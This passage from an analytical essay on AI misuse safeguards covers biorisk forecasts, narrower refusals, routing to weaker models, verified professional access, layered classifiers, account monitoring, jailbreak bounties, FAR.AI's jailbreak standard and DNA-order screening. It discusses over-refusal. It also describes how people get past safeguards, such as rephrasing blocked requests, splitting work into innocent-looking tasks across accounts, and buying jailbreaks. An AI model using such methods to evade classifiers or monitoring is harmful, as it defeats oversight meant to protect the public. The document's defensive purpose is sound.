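Another way to estimate a safeguard's effect is to ask experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028.

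The median specialist put it at 0.3%. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, the estimate rose to 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if, in that same scenario, AI companies took measures against jailbreaks and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. By these estimates, the measures together would remove nearly nine tenths of the increase. Because the survey combined them, we can't tell from these figures how much of the benefit came from the AI safeguards and how much from checking DNA orders.

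Forecasters can account for things a formula leaves out, such as switching or a change in the number of attempts. But their reasoning is hard to check, and this group underestimated AI's abilities. Most thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute found that an OpenAI model had already done so by April 2025.

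Building a model step by step doesn't remove the uncertainty either. Righetti estimates a 1% yearly chance that a lone attacker would cause an epidemic with help from a capable AI that has no safeguards, with a plausible range from 0.15% to 13%. Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They suggest choosing cautious values, but warn that too much caution would produce false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

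Some of the uncertainty cancels out when a company only wants to compare two safeguards. The number of attempts and the damage per success multiply every line of the worked example equally, so the safeguards remove 72% of the uplift whether there are 20 attempts a year or 2,000. But to decide whether the remaining 28% is acceptable, the company needs to know both the number of attempts and the damage per success, which are among the hardest numbers to estimate.

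## Which safeguard designs follow, and what does each cost?

Refusing fewer harmless requests is probably the least burdensome way to reduce circumvention, because it gives honest users less reason to look for a bypass. It does nothing about people who want harmful help. Stopping them takes screening, identity checks and monitoring, which can also block honest users' work, reduce their privacy or exclude them from the service. A provider's safeguards no longer apply once someone moves to another provider or a downloaded model.

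### Narrower refusals and partial answers

Narrower refusals mainly help people with ordinary questions, such as students and nurses. In August 2026, Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology block. It rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts to comment, retrained the classifier on new examples, and checked that the retrained version still caught harmful requests. Fable 5 can now help users interpret lab results, and it gives health workers more support with clinical tasks.

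More precise rules can't settle every case. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. A question about how those toxins work could come from a drug developer or a poisoner, and a classifier can't distinguish the two from the question alone.

One safeguard design blocks requests according to whether attackers or defenders would gain more from an answer. For hacking, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual uses, such as breaking into a company's network to test its security, are everyday work for security professionals but just as useful to criminals. Low-risk dual uses mostly serve defence, and benign uses include debugging. Anthropic wants Fable 5's classifiers to block prohibited and high-risk requests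 and allow benign ones. The classifiers also block many low-risk requests as a safety margin, and the company has the most room to reduce refusals in this category.

A model can also answer part of a request. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants a demonstration attack on a published software flaw to check that a repair has worked. The standard model either flags the chat or declines to write the attack and offers other help, such as a tool that finds affected systems. Such a tool is enough for someone who only wants to know whether they are at risk, but a user testing a repair still can't confirm that it worked.

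An attacker could combine many partial answers, much as the hackers who used Claude split their work into innocent-looking tasks. Screening whole conversations makes this harder, unless the attacker spreads the requests over several accounts. OpenAI's example also doesn't show whether people who get a partial answer stop trying.

OpenAI and Anthropic both encourage blocked users to try again. OpenAI's notice suggests rephrasing the request if the flag seems wrong, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that editing the previous message often helps. This is good advice for someone whose harmless question was wrongly flagged, but users also learn from it that different wording may get a different result. Anthropic lets users report a wrong block, but it uses the reports to improve its classifiers, so reporting a block doesn't get the current question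 answered.

### Sending risky requests to a weaker model

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a milder alternative to refusal. When a classifier detected a potentially risky request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model by collecting its answers, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. The user sees a notice, and the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions involved no switch. But this is an average, and biologists could have seen a switch in almost every session at launch.

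Sending high-risk requests to the older Opus 4.8 reduces harm by limiting the uplift hackers get from Fable 5. Anthropic found that Fable 5 with its safeguards on performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests, while the same underlying model scored far higher without them. A hacker whose requests all go to Opus 4.8 therefore gains nothing from Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

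Sending blocked requests to a substitute model works only while the substitute is weak enough, and how weak depends on the subject. By September 2026, Anthropic was sending blocked biology requests to the newer Opus 5 but still sending blocked hacking requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic also runs classifiers on Opus 5 that can pass hacking requests to Opus 4.8.

Attackers can learn from the notice which attempts have failed. Hiding the switch would be worse for honest users, who might rely on the weaker model's answer without knowing it. Anthropic instead tries to disrupt coordinated attacks by charging for certain requests that its classifiers block before the model has written anything. It does this for biology, where its classifiers make relatively few mistakes, but not for hacking.

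If users are charged for blocked requests at Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a blocked request of 1,000 tokens would cost a cent. At a cent each, the 198,000 attempts that testers made on the final version of Anthropic's weapons classifiers would have cost about $2,000. A hobbyist might give up at that price, but a state-backed group would hardly notice it. People whom the classifier blocks by mistake also have to pay.

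### Verified access for professionals

Drug developers and security testers need the stronger model for exactly the work that it blocks. Verified access gives them fewer restrictions once they have proved who they are or what they do. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* had these rules in October 2026:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, building attack tools | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |
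| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Individuals must show government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations that want Red Team Access must state that they run background checks and use phishing-resistant logins. They must also provide evidence of their work, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report. The US government helps review applications for Specialized Access. No tier permits extortion, election interference or the mass destruction of data.

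OpenAI has a similar scheme. In its example, a verified user who asks for the demonstration attack gets it, along with a vulnerable server to try it on. If the user then asks to run the attack against a live website, the model offers only defensive checks. A more permissive model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, will carry out the live test for users who have passed stricter verification. OpenAI chose these examples, so they illustrate its policy but don't show how reliably the models follow it.

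In biology, OpenAI places more of the responsibility on the user's employer. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires an organisation to name someone to watch for insider threats and report suspected misuse within 24 hours. The organisation must also cover OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim over use that broke the terms. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

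There is very little data on uptake. Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders* reports OpenAI's target of reaching thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. Anthropic says high demand is delaying its Red Team reviews, but a few hundred applications could be enough to delay a small staff. In biology, Anthropic has announced only that it has enrolled the first participants in a programme it is setting up with the US government. Neither company seems to have published how many people it has approved, or whether verified users make fewer attempts to get past the remaining restrictions.

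An identity check can't detect bad intentions. A criminal who works for a real security firm would pass, and someone using a stolen account might too. Anthropic makes stolen access less useful by requiring safer logins and, where it allows access keys, replacing them at least every seven days. More importantly, a team of 75 people with a stated purpose is much easier to monitor than millions of strangers. The provider gives up some control over what the model will say in exchange for knowing whom to investigate.

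Excluding trustworthy people is a more serious problem. Individuals can't get beyond Defense Access, however skilled they are, and OpenAI's biology scheme is closed to anyone without an organisation. A large company can use an annual report or an audit certificate to prove that it takes security seriously. Anthropic offers small testing firms another route, but they still need a business registration at least a year old and two certified testers. A self-taught tester in a poor country, where fewer employers pay for certificates, could be just as trustworthy but unable to prove it.

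*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes that research institutions vouch for their own staff, whom they know better than an AI company does. Institutions could also sponsor outsiders, such as independent researchers, and requirements would be stricter for more dangerous tools. Feldman and colleagues argue that people without an institution seldom need tools that could design a pandemic virus. That argument is reasonable for specialised design tools, but less so for a general chatbot that also answers medical questions.

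Sponsorship may not help many outsiders. An institution that repeatedly vouches for the wrong people can lose access for everyone, so it has good reason to turn strangers away. Feldman and colleagues would treat a refusal to sponsor someone as a further sign of risk, although it may only mean that nobody at the institution knew the applicant.

### Screening requests, reasoning and answers

Layered screening affects every user because classifiers check every message. Timm and colleagues recommend screening the model's reasoning as well as the request and the answer. Screening the reasoning gives a monitor another chance to detect a disguised request.

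An extra layer helps most when it catches attacks that the others miss. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks independently, only 0.1% of attacks get past all three. If half of the attacks each layer misses would also get past the other two, at least 5% get through. It therefore helps if the layers check different things, such as the wording of a request and the content of an answer. Extra layers also increase false refusals. Three layers that each block 1% of honest requests could together block almost 3%.

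At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic reported that a bounty programme had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. An outside tester sent the model single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none. But the UK AI Security Institute had already made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short test. The layered safeguards seem very good at stopping people who copy public methods, but less certain to stop experts.

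Screening can also block users over text that someone else wrote, because Anthropic's checks cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results. A security analyst could lose access to Fable 5 halfway through a job because of a document a client sent.

### Tracking accounts and banning users

An attacker may get past good screening by splitting a project into requests that each look harmless. To catch this, a provider has to look at what an account does over time. In Feldman and colleagues' scheme, the provider compares the user's activity with their declared purpose. Designing proteins that resemble a virus's fits a project to develop a flu vaccine, but not one to analyse mitochondrial DNA. Once enough warning signs accumulate, a person reviews the account, and software never suspends anyone on its own.

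Human review matters because hostile users are rare. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, 100 of them hostile, and its software flags 90% of the hostile accounts and 0.1% of the honest ones. It would flag 90 hostile accounts and about 1,000 honest ones, so automatic bans would remove about 11 honest users for every hostile one. If reviewers cleared 95% of the flagged honest accounts and confirmed 90% of the flagged hostile ones, the provider would ban 81 hostile users and about 50 honest ones. The honest users who are banned would still need a way to appeal.

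Tracking also requires the provider to keep records of what people ask. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days and promises to use it only for safety, to log every time a person looks at it and to delete it afterwards in almost all cases. According to InfoQ (2026), Microsoft stopped offering Fable 5 to its own staff because the policy conflicted with Microsoft's rule against retention. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* concedes that the policy "carries real costs".

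Some organisations are exempt, and Anthropic is developing a way for eligible ones to store the data on systems they control. Someone with a private medical question lacks the bargaining power to get either arrangement. People who know that a provider records their conversations may also stop asking about illness, drugs or suicidal thoughts, even when the model would have given a helpful answer.

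Identity checks make bans harder to evade, but they leave somebody holding a large collection of identity documents. To block fewer legitimate requests, Anthropic uses signs that an account is trustworthy. Honest users are then blocked less often in return for being tracked, but an old account with a good record becomes more valuable to a thief.

Bans are a poor response to people in distress. Closing Adam Raine's account would have ended the harmful answers without getting him any help.

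### Bounties and fast patching

Bounties and patches work best against people who copy methods, because they shorten the time a method keeps working. Clymer and colleagues suggest that a provider should also buy jailbreaks on black markets once the price falls to what a novice might pay. Almost anyone could afford a universal jailbreak on sale for $500, so it makes sense for the provider to buy and block it. However, the payment rewards the seller, who may look for another.

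After the US government lifted its order against Fable 5, Anthropic opened a reporting programme on HackerOne, a platform where researchers report security flaws. It also began setting up a team to watch for urgent reports around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start adding defences as soon as it confirms the severity.

Each patch can block legitimate work, so a provider needs criteria for deciding which harmless bypasses to leave unpatched. Anthropic's draft severity scale runs from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools would normally score 0, even if it is easy to find and use. The Amazon technique would probably have scored 0, but Anthropic patched it while working with the government to restore access. The patch added very little protection and caused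 more false refusals for programmers.

Anthropic argued during the suspension that if governments recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, companies could release almost nothing. Anthropic was defending its own product, but the UK AI Security Institute's unbroken record of successful attacks supports the argument. A provider can still promise to fix serious bypasses by a deadline, and outsiders can check whether it does.

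### When a workaround means the rule is wrong

Following the advice of Kirlappos and colleagues to learn from workarounds, an AI provider could review a sample of successful bypasses and look at what each one obtained. Anthropic's categories of hacking request suggest how it might respond:

| What the user obtained | Likely problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Benign help, such as debugging | The rule is too broad | Narrow it |
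| Low-risk help, such as finding flaws that other tools already find | The safety margin may be too wide | Narrow it if attackers would gain little |
| High-risk help, such as breaking into a network to test it | The provider doesn't know who is asking | Offer verified access |
| Prohibited help, such as writing ransomware | The safeguard has a hole | Patch it |

The advice fails when the user is hostile. If a poisoner gets around a safeguard, that shows where the safeguard is weak, but it is not a reason to relax the rule.

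Complaints can also mislead a provider, because malicious users can be angrier about refusals than honest ones, and a group of fraudsters could submit the feedback form many times. What a person obtained is better evidence than their annoyance or stated reason. But a harmless-looking answer can be one piece of a harmful project, which might be visible only in the account's wider history.

### A minimum standard for every provider

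FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard to stop blocked users from moving to a provider with weaker safeguards. Under this standard, no known or easily discovered version of the jailbreaks on a set list should reliably produce usable help with cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons. The list has 67 building blocks, most adapted from public sources, which can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. Timm and colleagues argue that any leading developer could meet the standard with publicly described defences that its competitors already use.

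Meeting the standard would not make a model secure, partly because the standard leaves out attacks that adapt to a model's replies. The scoring is also lenient toward models. When Timm and colleagues compared their automated scoring with human judgements of 600 attempts, it had missed 23.6% of the successful ones. If it missed the same share everywhere, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% needed to count as universal.

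A developer could also prepare its model for this particular test, but there are too many combinations to do this by memorising wording. A model that resisted most of them would be harder for unskilled people to attack. FAR.AI plans to revise the list as attackers and defenders develop new methods.

A common standard also disadvantages honest users, who can currently try another chatbot when one wrongly refuses them. FAR.AI limits that harm by choosing test requests with little or no legitimate use, so a provider can pass without refusing ordinary professional work. But a provider could still pass by refusing almost everything in these subjects, unless the standard also set a maximum rate of false refusals.

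Anthropic supports a voluntary industry standard and wants governments to turn such rules into regulation that applies equally to all leading developers. It has a commercial interest in this because its models already did well in FAR.AI's tests and some competitors' models did not.

Feldman and colleagues suggest that providers of biological tools also share lists of people they have banned. A banned user could then no longer switch to another provider the same day, at least under the same name. But a scientist banned by mistake would lose access to every provider on the system, and a hostile user would still get through with a false identity.

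### Safeguards for open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model can filter dangerous material out of the training data. This seems more promising than trying to remove dangerous knowledge after training, because a little retraining can restore it.

Someone who downloads a filtered model can supply the missing material by retraining the model or pasting documents into a conversation. But they have to find the right documents, which is difficult for a novice, so filtering should work better against novices than against specialists. It is also better suited to preventing weapons research than hacking, because writing an attack on software draws on much of the same knowledge as ordinary programming.

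Filtering also makes the model less useful to legitimate researchers, and verifying their identity can't restore what the developer left out. They could instead use a hosted model with verified access, if they qualify and can send their data to another company. A hospital that runs its own model to protect patient records might not have that option.

Nobody can recall copies of released weights, so most testing has to happen before release. Retraining the model for harmful tasks, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, is a much better test than checking whether the original version refuses. A developer could also offer a new model as a hosted service for a few months before releasing the weights. The developer would then have time to find dangerous abilities while it could still withdraw access, but everyone who needs a private copy would have to wait.

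### Defences that don't depend on the model

Some defences work whichever model an attacker uses, and even if the attacker uses none. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organisations early access to its strongest models so that they can fix flaws in their software. InfoQ reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in a month. A separate scan of over 1,000 open-source projects found 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of them serious.

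Finding a flaw protects users only after someone fixes it and they install the fix. Publishing the fix can also help attackers, who can study it to work out what the flaw was. Safeguards on hosted models give maintainers extra months to fix flaws, but small open-source projects may not have the staff to use that time. Funding repairs could therefore protect people whom further improvements to a chatbot's classifiers would not.

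In biology, an attacker usually needs physical materials as well as information. Feldman and colleagues point out that most computer-designed proteins have no practical effect until someone tests them in a laboratory. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check both the customer and the order. These checks also work against people who got their design from a textbook or a downloaded model. The specialists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected such checks, combined with measures against jailbreaks, to remove most of the extra risk from AI.

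Checks on DNA orders have some of the same drawbacks as checks on AI users. They delay legitimate work, reveal what a laboratory is planning, and are hardest on researchers without a well-known employer. A seller that skips the checks can also attract the customers whom other sellers turn away, so the checks work much better when the law requires them of every seller.
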